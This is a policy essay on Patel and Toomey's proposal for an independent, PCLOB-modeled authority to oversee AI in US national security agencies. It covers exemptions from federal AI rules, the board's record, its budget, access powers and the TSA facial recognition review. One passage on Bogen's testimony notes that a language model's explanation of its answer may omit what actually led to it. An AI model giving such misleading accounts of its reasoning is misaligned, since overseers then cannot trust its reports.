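# Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey's proposal for independent oversight of national security AI, modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

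## The gap in the rules for national security AI, and the board offered as a model

On April 26, 2024, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey proposed on the legal blog Just Security that Congress have an independent body oversee artificial intelligence in American national security agencies. In their article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, they write that Congress could enlarge the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, or the board), a five-member federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. Congress could instead create a new agency modeled on the board. Patel and Toomey call either body the AI oversight authority.

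Patel and Toomey both came to AI from work on surveillance. Patel co-directs the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school. Earlier, she developed the legislation that created an independent inspector general for the New York Police Department. Toomey is deputy director of the National Security Project at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to his Just Security author page, he has litigated against US surveillance programs and represented Asian American scientists whom the government wrongly investigated and prosecuted.

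The idea is a few months older than the April article, which added a design for the institution. In December 2023 the Senate closed a series of "AI Insight Forums" with a 21-person panel on national security that included Patel and Toomey. In her written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), Patel asked Congress either to expand the board's mandate and resources to cover AI outside counterterrorism or to set up a new body. She also called for applying the administration's AI principles to intelligence agencies, passing a comprehensive privacy law, requiring more disclosure, and giving people better ways to challenge decisions. Two weeks later the pair repeated the call for a PCLOB-like body in *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, where they noted that most of the executives and former officials on the panel had pressed for faster adoption.

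### The exemption

In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum safeguards for federal agencies' use of AI. Agencies had to disclose their uses of AI and presume that many of them affected people's rights or safety. For those uses they had to follow minimum risk management practices, including telling people about decisions made with AI and letting them contest the outcome. The memorandum exempted AI in national security systems. Such AI would instead follow policies from the Defense Department and related agencies, as the law firm Mintz explained in *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

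A national security system is, roughly, a government information system used for intelligence or military purposes. The statutory definition covers systems used for intelligence activities, military command and control, or weapons, as well as systems that handle classified information. It excludes routine office software such as payroll. OMB (2023) included the exemption for national security systems in its first draft. Public commenters objected that agencies could use it to shield systems with only a trivial national security purpose, including policing and immigration systems. OMB (2024) noted the objection in its summary of comments and kept the exemption.

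Patel's Senate statement shows that this was one of three overlapping exemptions. A 2022 statute, the Advancing American AI Act, had already exempted the intelligence agencies entirely and excused the Defense Department from listing its AI uses. A third exemption covered "sensitive law enforcement" and other protected information. Together, the three meant that an agency did not have to list even a program it had already described publicly to Congress.

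Some of these programs affect people inside the United States every day. Patel and Toomey point to the Department of Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System, which uses secret algorithms to pick out travelers for closer scrutiny. They also cite the department's domestic intelligence office, which used social media monitoring tools in 2020 to assemble dossiers on racial justice protesters. Their earlier April article, *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an FBI system that uses AI to score incoming tips, but whose published privacy assessment doesn't mention AI. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these systems count as national security systems, which was part of Patel and Toomey's complaint. An agency that decides whether its own systems qualify has some reason to read the definition broadly.

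### Why the courts do not close the gap

Patel and Toomey argue that people affected by national security AI have little chance to request the records behind a decision and challenge it before a judge. Agencies seldom tell people that an algorithm helped decide their case, so most never learn that there is anything to contest. Those who do sue find that the relevant facts are classified, and the government uses secrecy to keep the court from reviewing the program at all. Machine learning makes a challenge harder still, because even a litigant who got past the classification problem might not know what data the developers used to train the model or what rules it follows.

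The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this pairing of secret programs with opaque models a "double black box". Patel (2025) reviews Deeks's book of that name in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* and agrees with her that the pairing hampers Congress, inspectors general and the government's own lawyers as well as judges.

Courts can provide some oversight. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence surveillance in secret, has issued opinions that the government later declassified in part, and the public learned from them how some programs work and where agencies broke the rules. Patel suggests that the court could also examine the use of AI when it reviews surveillance procedures. But its jurisdiction covers only surveillance under one statute, so it could not review a watchlist or a targeting tool.

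The proposed remedy fits this argument less closely than the article's title suggests. If the problem is that individuals cannot challenge decisions, a review board does not solve it, because the board does not hear their cases. Patel and Toomey concede that the board's work is "no substitute" for notice and remedies. A board can supply the information that secrecy keeps from courts and the public, which is a narrower role, but one that other remedies often depend on.

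### The rules since 2024

Six months after the proposal, the Biden administration wrote rules for the exempt systems. It published the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, with a companion document that contained the details, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibited some uses of AI, including tracking people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, making the final determination of someone's immigration status, and removing the human from decisions critical to nuclear weapons use. It classed others as high-impact, among them real-time biometric tracking for military or police action and labeling a person as a suspected terrorist. Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to weigh benefits against risks, test the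 system in realistic conditions, look for discriminatory error and train the operators. It could use the system only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

So for a time the gap was much smaller than the one Patel and Toomey had described in April. The remaining question was who would check the systems. The framework called for evaluation by an "independent reviewing authority", but it required only that the reviewer have no direct part in developing the system, so the agency's own chief AI officer could qualify. NSM-25 also required yearly inventories of high-impact systems but, as Patel pointed out, did not provide for making them public.

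On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order on AI that led to both sets of rules. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required OMB to revise its guidance, as the law firm Akin reported in *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, still requires civilian agencies to follow minimum risk practices for high-impact AI. It also keeps, almost word for word, the 2023 draft's exemption for AI that forms part of a national security system.

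NSM-25 outlasted the order behind it by more than sixteen months, until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, rescinded it along with its "associated guidance". NSPM-11 forbids the national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. It also gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a policy for AI in these systems that should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". It is unclear whether they met that deadline, which fell in early September, and NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the policy.

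National security systems therefore remain exempt from the civilian rules. General law, NSPM-11 and the agencies' own policies govern them instead. In 2025 OMB referred agencies to three of those policies: the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's AI ethics principles, and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. All three predate NSM-25. NSPM-11 did not revoke them by name, though it ordered the weapons directive rewritten within the same 90 days.

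Experts disagree about how much changed in June 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no counterpart to the old lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of expert assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, he points out that both presidents based the system on human responsibility within the chain of command. The texts support both readings. Horowitz is right about the principle of accountability, but the new memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, whereas the 2024 framework listed specific things an analyst could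 not do. Both presidents left the checking to the agencies, which matters more for the proposal.

Meanwhile, agencies kept adopting AI. In a March 2026 notice on using AI with classified information, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, acknowledged that adoption often outpaces guidance and risk policies (ISOO 2026). The White House cited "surging demand" as a reason for faster adoption in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the fact sheet it issued with NSPM-11.

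In one public dispute over the terms of military use, the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits on its model, which barred its use in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, observes in the Council on Foreign Relations assessment that the episode left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. Nguyen would have Congress decide. The public learned of the limits largely through this dispute, and such disputes are not a dependable source of oversight.

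### The board

The board grew out of an earlier expansion of secret power. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission recommended that the government share more information and centralize control of intelligence. It also observed that no office had the job to "look across the government at the actions we are taking to protect ourselves" and make sure that someone had considered liberty, so it asked for a board to do that.

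Congress and the White House needed three attempts to create an independent oversight board, according to PCLOB's *History and Mission*. President George W. Bush set up a President's Board on Safeguarding Americans' Civil Liberties in 2004. Later that year, Congress created the first Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board inside the Executive Office of the President, and the President's Board then stopped meeting. In 2007, Congress moved the new board out of the president's office and made it an independent agency within the executive branch.

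The board's statute, 42 USC 2000ee, provides for a full-time chair and four part-time members. The president appoints all five, with Senate confirmation, to six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and before appointing a member of another party, the president must consult that party's leaders in Congress. The board needs a quorum of three members to conduct official business.

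In its oversight role, the board reviews what agencies do to protect the country from terrorism and whether they protect privacy and civil liberties in doing so. In its advisory role, it comments on proposed laws, regulations and policies before they take effect. When an agency wants to keep or enlarge a power, the board must consider whether the need for that power is balanced with privacy and civil liberties, whether anyone adequately supervises its use, and whether there are guidelines to limit it.

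The board cannot order an agency to do anything. Its leverage comes from reporting to Congress, which it does at least twice a year. The reports must identify any proposal that the government carried out against the board's advice.

The board is best known for its work on the Section 215 program, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' call records in bulk. In January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the program, a three-member majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorize it. The board had access to the classified case files but found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The majority recommended ending the program, with two members dissenting, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection in June 2015.

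It is hard to say how much of that was the board's doing. A federal appeals court had ruled the program unlawful a month earlier, in a suit that the ACLU could bring only because a leaked court order showed whose records the government was taking. The case supports the point about notice. It also suggests that a board is most useful for questions that can be answered only with access to the files. A judge could decide whether the statute allowed the program, but establishing that it had achieved so little required that access.

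Section 702 lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants, and the agencies also collect some Americans' messages in the process. In 2014 the board found the core of the program lawful and valuable, but it was concerned about how many of Americans' communications the program collected and about agents' searches for them, and it recommended tighter limits. In a second report, in September 2023, a three-to-two majority urged Congress to require approval from the surveillance court for searches aimed at Americans. Congress did not adopt that requirement. A House amendment to require warrants failed in a 212-212 tie, and the president signed a two-year renewal without it on April 20, 2024, six days before Patel and Toomey published their proposal.

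Patel and Toomey say the board "contributed substantially to public understanding and reform debates" on both programs. That seems a fair description of its influence on Section 702, since lawmakers debated the board's recommendation but narrowly declined to adopt it.

Patel and Toomey are more critical of the board's report on Executive Order 12333, which they mention as a case where the board fell short and which critics found weak. The order dates from 1981 and governs much of the intelligence collection that agencies carry out overseas. The board's public report, released in 2021, mostly explained the order and the agencies' rules under it. The report is an awkward precedent for the proposal because, of the three subjects, surveillance under the order most resembles national security AI. Such surveillance mostly takes place without a court's approval and under rules that the executive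 branch writes for itself.

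## What the new authority would review, and the people and money it would need

Patel and Toomey keep the outline of the board's statute in the U.S. Code and change most of its terms. In their Just Security article, they recommend the same mandate whether Congress enlarges the board or creates a new agency:

| Topic | Board's statute | Proposed AI oversight authority |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Executive branch actions to protect the nation from terrorism | All AI in national security systems |
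| Interests to protect | Privacy and civil liberties | Privacy, civil liberties and civil rights |
| Period of review | Continual review of policies, procedures and their implementation | The full life of a system, from the decision to deploy it through later changes, including its audits and impact assessments |
| Ending a program | No express provision, though the board has recommended it | Express power to recommend that an agency stop using a system |
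| Advice | Proposed and existing laws, regulations and policies on counterterrorism | The same role for national security AI, including advice before launch |

### Wider scope and civil rights

The board may currently review an AI system only if an agency uses it against terrorism. When the board announced a public forum on AI in May 2024, a month after the proposal, it limited the topic to counterterrorism. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied in *Comments of Patrick G. Eddington* (2024) that he knew of no public details about how intelligence agencies used AI even for counterterrorism.

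Patel and Toomey worry that a counterterrorism mandate could miss cases like the targeting of racial justice protesters, which the government justified as protecting federal monuments. The Homeland Security intelligence office that produced the dossiers on protesters used a tool called Tangles. Patel told the Senate that the software supposedly infers the sentiments people express and maps the online activity of protesters, their friends and their families. The department's lawyers later found that the office had faced pressure to support the Trump administration's political messaging.

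Guarding monuments is not counterterrorism, so the board might have lacked authority to review Tangles. It could have reviewed another part of the same response, because the FBI had counterterrorism teams look for supposed antifa terrorists among the protesters. The board's authority can therefore depend on how an agency describes its purpose. Purpose would matter much less under the proposed mandate, because the Homeland Security office belongs to the intelligence community and the definition of a national security system covers all intelligence activities.

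Patel and Toomey also cite counterintelligence programs that targeted Chinese Americans. Counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies, can also fall outside the board's mandate. They don't describe a particular AI system in these programs, but the example shows why they want the statute to name civil rights. Reviewers who looked only at privacy might find that agents handled each person's data lawfully and never check whether a system flagged Chinese Americans more often than other people. Patel and Toomey note that the board's public reports had not focused on effects on racial or minority groups.

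Patel and Toomey supported the civil rights clause by citing President Biden's executive order on AI and the 2024 OMB guidance, both of which recognized algorithmic discrimination. Neither is still in force, so unless Congress defines algorithmic discrimination itself, the authority's reading of the term could change with each president. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board already attaches a notice to its old budget documents saying that any portion inconsistent with Trump's orders on diversity programs and "gender ideology" is "inoperative and discontinued".

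The new authority would cover the systems that the OMB guidance exempts from its civilian rules, but some other sensitive systems would still go without close review. According to Patel, OMB's 2023 draft let an agency's chief AI officer waive the minimum safeguards for systems that held sensitive law enforcement information, without telling the public. The new authority could not examine such a system unless it also counted as a national security system. Patel and Toomey also leave open whether the authority would review covert operations, which they say the board does not review.

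### Review over a system's life and the power to recommend ending it

The board's statute already calls for continual review, so the clause on a system's full life mostly spells out what that means for AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to study AI and defense, explained why this matters in *Upholding Democratic Values*, a chapter of its final report. Models can change as their data changes or as they interact with other models, so a system that meets its requirements when an agency approves it may not meet them later. A finding about a model's error rate may be out of date after the next update, whereas the board's legal analysis of the NSA's call records program remained useful for as long as the program ran in the same way.

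Patel described to the Senate an FBI facial recognition system that shows what a reviewer could look for. The FBI tested how often the system found a person who was in its database, but only in one scenario. It did not test how often the system matched the wrong person. The FBI reasoned that the system could not produce a false positive because it only generated leads, up to 50 per search. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, objected in 2016 that this testing gave an incomplete view of the system's accuracy.

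Without such an error rate, it is hard to apply the balancing test that Patel and Toomey take from the board, which weighs the need for a program against the need to protect privacy and civil liberties. They call the test workable, but the statute does not say what to do when the two sides are close. They add a stricter standard for decisions to end a system. The authority could recommend that an agency stop using one if the need for it did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, so a close case would go against the system.

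The board recommended ending the call records program without a clause expressly allowing it to, so this clause mainly protects the new authority from an argument that it has exceeded its role. The standard resembles the one in OMB's 2024 guidance, but OMB expected agencies to stop using a system that failed the test, whereas the authority could only advise them to stop.

### Whether advice is enough

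An agency can ignore advice, and will often want to if it has come to depend on an AI system. Eleven Democratic members of Congress described the board's influence in detail in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), filed in the lawsuit over the president's dismissal of board members. Patel was one of their lawyers. The members cite the end of the call records program and say that Congress enacted "almost half" of the recommendations in the board's 2023 report on Section 702.

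Their own list is less impressive. It contains ten of the report's 26 recommendations, or 38 percent, and Congress adopted some of those only in part. The ten include six of the 19 that a majority of the board supported and four of the seven from the two members in the minority. One of those four widened the use of Section 702 data by letting agencies search it to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. The board plainly influenced the law, but Congress left out the court approval that the majority had urged.

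A smaller case may be more relevant to AI. Patel and Toomey found the board's review of Executive Order 12333 weak, but as part of it the board's staff recommended that CIA analysts write down a justification whenever they searched for information about Americans. After the CIA released the recommendation in 2022, Senator Ron Wyden asked the agency's director at a public hearing to adopt it. The director promised to do so within six months and testified a year later that the CIA had done it, so the change required a senator's public request but no new law.

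Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, so lawmakers regularly need advice about it, and agencies that want it renewed have a reason to compromise. This gives the board an advantage that an AI authority would usually lack, because most AI systems have no such deadline. The authority would depend more on hearings and on members of Congress willing to press an agency, as in the CIA case.

### Staff and budget

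At the end of 2023, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had 25 staff, one of them identified as a technologist. Patel and Toomey counted eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments since the board's creation. That is about one new report every two years since 2007, although the board lacked a quorum for part of that time. A new authority working at this pace could review only a few of the AI systems that agencies are adopting.

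The board's 2023 budget was $12.3 million. Patel and Toomey compare it with the budgets of the inspectors general for Homeland Security ($214.9 million, about 17 times as much) and the Justice Department ($149 million, about 12 times as much). They also cite an estimate that the government spent $175 billion in 2018 on counterterrorism, the activity the board oversaw, and the board's budget was about seven cents for every $1,000 of that spending.

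These comparisons are rough. Inspectors general audit contracts and investigate fraud and employee misconduct, which takes many more people than writing policy reviews. Patel and Toomey acknowledge that those offices cover a broader range of issues, though each within a single department. The spending estimate is five years older than the board's budget, and much counterterrorism spending goes to things a privacy board has little reason to examine. The board is small by these ratios, but that doesn't establish how large an AI authority should be. Patel and Toomey ask for a "sizeable budget" without giving a figure.

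By the estimates in its *Congressional Budget Justifications*, PCLOB had about enough money for the work it planned, which complicates the claim that it was short of funds. The $12.3 million included $1.7 million left over from earlier years. The board had requested only $10.7 million for 2023, and its 2022 request put its full operating budget at $11.5 million. For 2019 it asked for just $5 million, partly because it had saved money while it lacked a quorum, and more funding would not have helped much while the seats were empty.

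Congress gave the board $13.7 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as the year before. The board has asked for $14.4 million for 2027, the same amount it requested but did not get for 2026. By April 2026 only one of its five seats was still filled, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

### Members and technical experts

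Patel and Toomey would make every member of the new authority full-time. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has four part-time members, who are paid for the days they work, up to a yearly limit. Patel and Toomey think this may have contributed to the board's high turnover and slow pace. By their count, only one member had served a full six years, and most had served about three.

Making members full-time would probably speed up the work but only partly fix the turnover. Under the statute, someone who joins the board partway through a term serves only the rest of it. If a seat stays empty for three years, the next member gets three years at most before needing a new appointment. Patel and Toomey would keep the renewable six-year term and do not address this rule. Full-time service might also put off computer scientists who would have to leave a university or company to join.

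The statute requires expertise in civil liberties and privacy. Patel and Toomey would add computer science, machine learning and experience in investigating the effects of AI. They also want Congress to authorize a committee of outside technical experts. The board can already hire consultants for short periods, so the committee would mainly add a standing group that board members could consult as the technology changed. Committee members would need security clearances to see most of the systems, and the statute provides for quick clearances only for board members and staff.

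Pay is another obstacle to hiring technologists. Patel and Toomey want the authority to have the same flexibility that the Department of Homeland Security was using to recruit a 50-person "AI Corps", twice the size of the board's entire staff. The board is already exempt from the ordinary federal pay scale and can set its own salaries up to a statutory ceiling, which Congress would probably have to raise to make much difference. The board can also borrow employees from other agencies at no cost, but a technologist on loan from the NSA would be in an awkward position when reviewing the NSA's models.

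### Enlarging the board or founding a new body

Patel and Toomey do not choose between the two options. Enlarging the board would be quicker and cheaper because it already has cleared staff and offices where they can read classified files. Such offices are expensive. When the board had to move in 2016, it requested $13.2 million for the move alone, compared with a total budget of $7.5 million the year before. An enlarged board could also review surveillance and AI together, for example if analysts used AI to search Section 702 data.

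The main risk is that AI oversight would stall whenever the board lacked a quorum, because it cannot open new projects without one. The board had no quorum in early 2026, so it could not have begun any AI reviews even if Congress had expanded its mandate then. It had also fallen to one voting member by March 2017, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), and did not regain a quorum until October 2018.

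Congress could require a new body to have full-time members and technical expertise from the start, and AI would not compete with counterterrorism for its attention. But the new body would need a budget, secure offices and a clear division of work with the board. Its members would also need nomination and confirmation, so vacancies could disable it as they have disabled the board. The board has one member and needs two more for a quorum, while a new body with the same quorum would need three. Enlarging the board therefore still looks easier, provided that the president and Senate fill its seats.

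In an earlier proposal, The Hill's *Caution ahead*, members of the AI commission and of the board, including Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, called for a temporary task force to study the government's use of AI beyond counterterrorism. It would have covered all federal agencies and recommended legal reforms, including ways to provide independent oversight across the government. Patel and Toomey cover less of the government, but they propose a permanent institution and describe how it should work.

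No bill since April 2024 appears to take either route. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Wyden and three other senators from both parties introduced in March, has a section on the board, but its heading concerns "parity and communications" between the board and the intelligence agencies, not authority over AI.

Other bills deal with AI but rely on existing overseers. In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) included an AI title in its annual intelligence bill that would have the Director of National Intelligence review the use of AI in targeting and require reports on novel uses. In *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, Senator Mark Kelly, who led some of the provisions, said they would provide accountability for potentially lethal decisions. But the director leads the intelligence community, so that review would be internal,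 and Patel and Toomey consider internal review inadequate on its own. The House version would give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, as summarized in PolicyRisk's *S4402*, would require officials to notify congressional committees and the surveillance court's presiding judges before giving an AI system access to raw surveillance data. These overseers from outside the executive branch would get early warning about one important group of systems, but they would have to find the time and technical staff to examine them.

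## Access to classified AI systems and publication of findings

Patel and Toomey think the board's existing powers to obtain information are a workable model, though they want Congress to expand them for AI. They are less satisfied with the board's record on publishing its findings.

### The board's access to information

By statute, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board may obtain relevant records, including classified ones, from any executive agency and interview the agency's employees whenever it finds this necessary for its work. If the board judges that an agency has unreasonably refused a request, it must report the refusal to the agency's head, who must then provide whatever the board determines it needs.

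This power is strong on paper because the board decides what is necessary, but the statute has no procedure for taking an agency to court. If the head of the agency also refuses, the board can do little except complain to the president, Congress or the public.

The board cannot itself subpoena people or companies outside the executive branch. A majority of its members must ask the attorney general to do so, and the attorney general has 30 days to issue the subpoena or explain in writing why not. An attorney general who refuses has another 30 days to notify the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, and the board must include the refusal in its reports to Congress. The attorney general also oversees the FBI, so when the board reviews an FBI system, it might need help from the official responsible for that system.

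Privacy and civil liberties officers inside the agencies also send the board reports twice a year, which can help it decide where to look.

These powers all serve the board's counterterrorism work, and Patel and Toomey say that covert operations fall outside that work. *Full Statement of Miranda Bogen* (Bogen, 2024) likewise lists AI that supports covert activity among the subjects that may be outside the board's authority but still need independent review. Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties in the digital age.

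Patel and Toomey write in Just Security that the board's reports have not mentioned any trouble getting information, but that oversight bodies usually have to negotiate over access. The lack of complaints is only mildly reassuring, because the board could not complain about a system it had not been told about, and an agency can add an AI model to an existing program without announcing a new one.

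### Notice of AI systems and access to models

The privacy officers may not know about every AI system in their agencies. Patel and Toomey would therefore have each agency head designate a senior official to notify the authority of any existing or proposed national security AI system. They would also give the authority any inventories of these systems that the White House required agencies to keep.

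With NSM-25's inventory requirement gone, the authority would depend heavily on the notifying official to learn about systems. Patel and Toomey set no deadline for the notice and no penalty for leaving a system out. Congress would probably need to set at least a deadline, since the authority could not give advice before a launch if it only learned about the launch afterward.

Patel and Toomey would give the authority access to the underlying data, training and testing processes, and model of any system it knew about. The board's statute already ends its list of accessible records with "other relevant material", which could cover all of these. Naming them would mainly prevent agency lawyers from arguing that a model is not a record.

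Patel and Toomey note that Congress considered such a change in 2021, apparently referring to H.R. 4469, a House bill from three Democrats and one Republican. According to LegiList's *AI in Counterterrorism Oversight Enhancement Act*, the bill would have had the board continually review AI used in counterterrorism and would have extended its access and subpoena powers to information about how developers trained and tested the technology. A House committee took up the bill on July 20, four days after its introduction, but it died in the House, according to LegiScan's *AI in Counterterrorism Oversight Enhancement Act* (2021). The bill was narrower than the 2024 proposal because it would have kept the board within counterterrorism.

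Reviewers need explicit access to AI systems because even an agency's complete documentation may not show how a model behaves. Bogen told the board that training involves considerable randomness, and that for some people a predictive model's errors vary so much that the results are effectively random. She also warned that common benchmarks are unlikely to detect many biases. In one experiment she cites, language models were more likely to suggest convicting speakers of African American English, or sentencing them to death, than speakers of standard American English. Reviewers also cannot rely on a language model's explanation of its answer, which may omit what actually led to it.

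To find problems like these, someone has to run the model on test cases, such as pairs of messages that differ only in dialect. Bogen thinks the board may not be able to "look under the hood" itself but should be able to make sure that agencies have done so, and to question the results. This was realistic in 2024, when the board had one technologist on its staff. Patel and Toomey's request for access to models makes sense only together with their request for more technical staff.

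A reviewer who relies on an agency's own tests may be unable to fill gaps in them. For example, the FBI's test reports on its facial recognition system did not include a rate of false matches. A reviewer with only those reports could have pointed out the omission but could not have determined the rate.

Some problems lie outside the model. Bogen describes intelligence analysts who use a drop-down menu to justify their choice of surveillance targets. She argues that "AI recommendation" should not be on that menu, or at least should never be enough without other evidence. A reviewer would find such a problem by examining the software and the analysts' records, which the board can already request.

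Contractors complicate access further. An agency that pays to use a commercial model may have neither the training data nor a copy of the model to hand over, even if it cooperates fully. The authority would then need the company's consent or a subpoena. Patel and Toomey say the subpoena power will be particularly important for AI, but they propose no change to the attorney general's control over it. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring agencies to write reviewers' access into their contracts, an option that Patel and Toomey do not discuss.

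### Publishing what the reviewers find

The board must make its reports public as far as the protection of classified information allows. Its reports to Congress must also be unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex where necessary. But the statute does not let the board declassify an agency's information.

The board's report on XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet data, exposed a weakness in this arrangement. Critics, including one of the board's own members, faulted the board for not seeking to declassify the report, but its duty to publish did not clearly require it to do so. The board can comply with the statute by keeping a classified report secret, even if nobody has asked the agency whether any of it could be released.

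Patel and Toomey would require the oversight authority to seek declassification of its reports, including by requesting release in the public interest, and to tell agencies when it thought they had classified information improperly or too broadly. This rule would have resolved the complaint about the board's inaction on XKeyscore, but the NSA could still have refused. The proposal sets no deadline for agencies to respond and provides no way to appeal a refusal. Congress could at least require the authority to report refusals, as the board already does for subpoenas.

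Even a small release can be useful, as the CIA's release of the staff recommendation on searches was to Senator Wyden. For AI, agencies might start by releasing the standards they use to decide whether a tool is ready. Eddington told the board that nobody outside government could independently assess those standards because they were not public. Publishing general testing standards would probably reveal less about intelligence operations than describing any one system.

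### The airport facial recognition review

The board has already reviewed one large AI system, the facial recognition that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to check travelers' identities at airports. The review took six years, according to the news site The Record. Travis LeBlanc, one of the members President Trump dismissed, told Hendrix (2025), in *Watching the Watchers*, that the review was the furthest along of the board's projects in February 2025. LeBlanc also said the board could not issue the report without a quorum. It came out on May 9, 2025, as a staff report, without the authority of a vote by the members.

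The staff concluded that facial recognition could match faces to identity documents better than human screeners. They recommended that TSA keep the program voluntary, explain it better to the public, and improve its procedures for protecting data and ensuring accuracy. The Washington Times (2025) called the result a "relatively clean bill of health".

The staff also found a more serious failing in the program's internal oversight. A directive of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, required its chief privacy officer to review the program's compliance with privacy rules. The officer had not done so, as EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) reports. TSA had disclosed no schedule for such reviews and had not committed to sharing the results with overseers. It was unclear whether the directive was still in force,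 so the staff recommended that the department clarify this.

The proposed powers would probably have changed little here. TSA did not need to notify anyone of a system that travelers could see at the checkpoint, and the staff published their findings without the new declassification duty. Access to the model might have let the staff test its accuracy themselves, including for different groups of travelers. But it would not have produced the missing privacy review, because the authority can review audits and impact assessments only if the agency has carried them out.

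The six-year wait was probably the bigger problem, and more staff and full-time members might have shortened it. TSA was expanding the program in the meantime. When the report appeared, the agency planned to bring the program to 430 airports and eventually make it mandatory, according to a summary Senator Jeff Merkley released with a related bill. The staff recommended keeping the program voluntary, but TSA was free to ignore the recommendation.

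Travelers' reports suggest another limit to what an agency's files can show. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, collected 420 scorecards from travelers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. In University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), the group says that 99 percent of the travelers got no spoken notice of their right to opt out and that half did not report seeing a sign. These travelers were probably not typical, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. Still, the right to opt out does little for people who don't know they have it, and reviewers would have to observe checkpoints or ask travelers to find out whether they know.

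The airport review is also an easier case than most the new authority would face. A checkpoint camera is probably not part of a national security system, so an agency with the mandate Patel and Toomey describe probably could not have reviewed it. The board could, because TSA screens passengers to prevent terrorism. If Congress enlarged the board, it would need to add the new mandate to the old one instead of replacing it.

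### The July 2024 forum

At the board's public forum on AI in counterterrorism on July 11, 2024, Bogen called for a "PCLOB for AI", a separate body to oversee AI across national security. She worried that AI would strain the board's limited resources and distract it from its other work. She suggested that in the meantime the board ask Congress for more money and limit itself to a few publicly announced "deep dives".

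Bogen proposed that the board examine whether AI recommendations influenced who became a surveillance target or went on a watchlist, and how far the people making the final decisions deferred to those recommendations. Bogen also proposed that it examine whether agencies with both civilian and security roles, such as the FBI, were using the national security label to avoid the OMB guidance.

She also warned that AI could let agencies get around rules written for human readers. If Congress required court approval for Section 702 searches aimed at Americans, as the board had recommended, an FBI agent could have an AI system read the resulting messages and report on the person's foreign contacts, then argue that no approval was needed because no human had read them. Intelligence agencies already argue that automated scanning is not a search of a message's contents if no human can review them.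 To catch this, a reviewer would need to understand both the software and the agency's legal reasoning, and so would need access to internal legal opinions as well as the proposed access to models.

EPIC and Eddington asked for firmer limits in written comments. EPIC (2024) argued that the government should never use facial recognition for surveillance and should use other AI only under robust safeguards. Eddington wanted Congress to bind agencies by law, because a new president can change executive orders and agency guidance.

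Eddington also imagined an FBI agent who gives an AI tool a list of facts about a man. The man has bought a rifle, 1,000 rounds of ammunition and two extremist books, and an informant reports that a white supremacist group is trying to recruit him. The tool suggests that he may be on the path to radicalization, but he is a doctoral student researching domestic extremism. Every fact in the list is correct, so a reviewer who checked only the data would miss the tool's faulty inference. Eddington doubts that any tool can make such predictions reliably. He cites a 2012 FBI survey of some 200 terrorism cases, which found that it could be difficult or impossible to predict what would radicalize a particular person.

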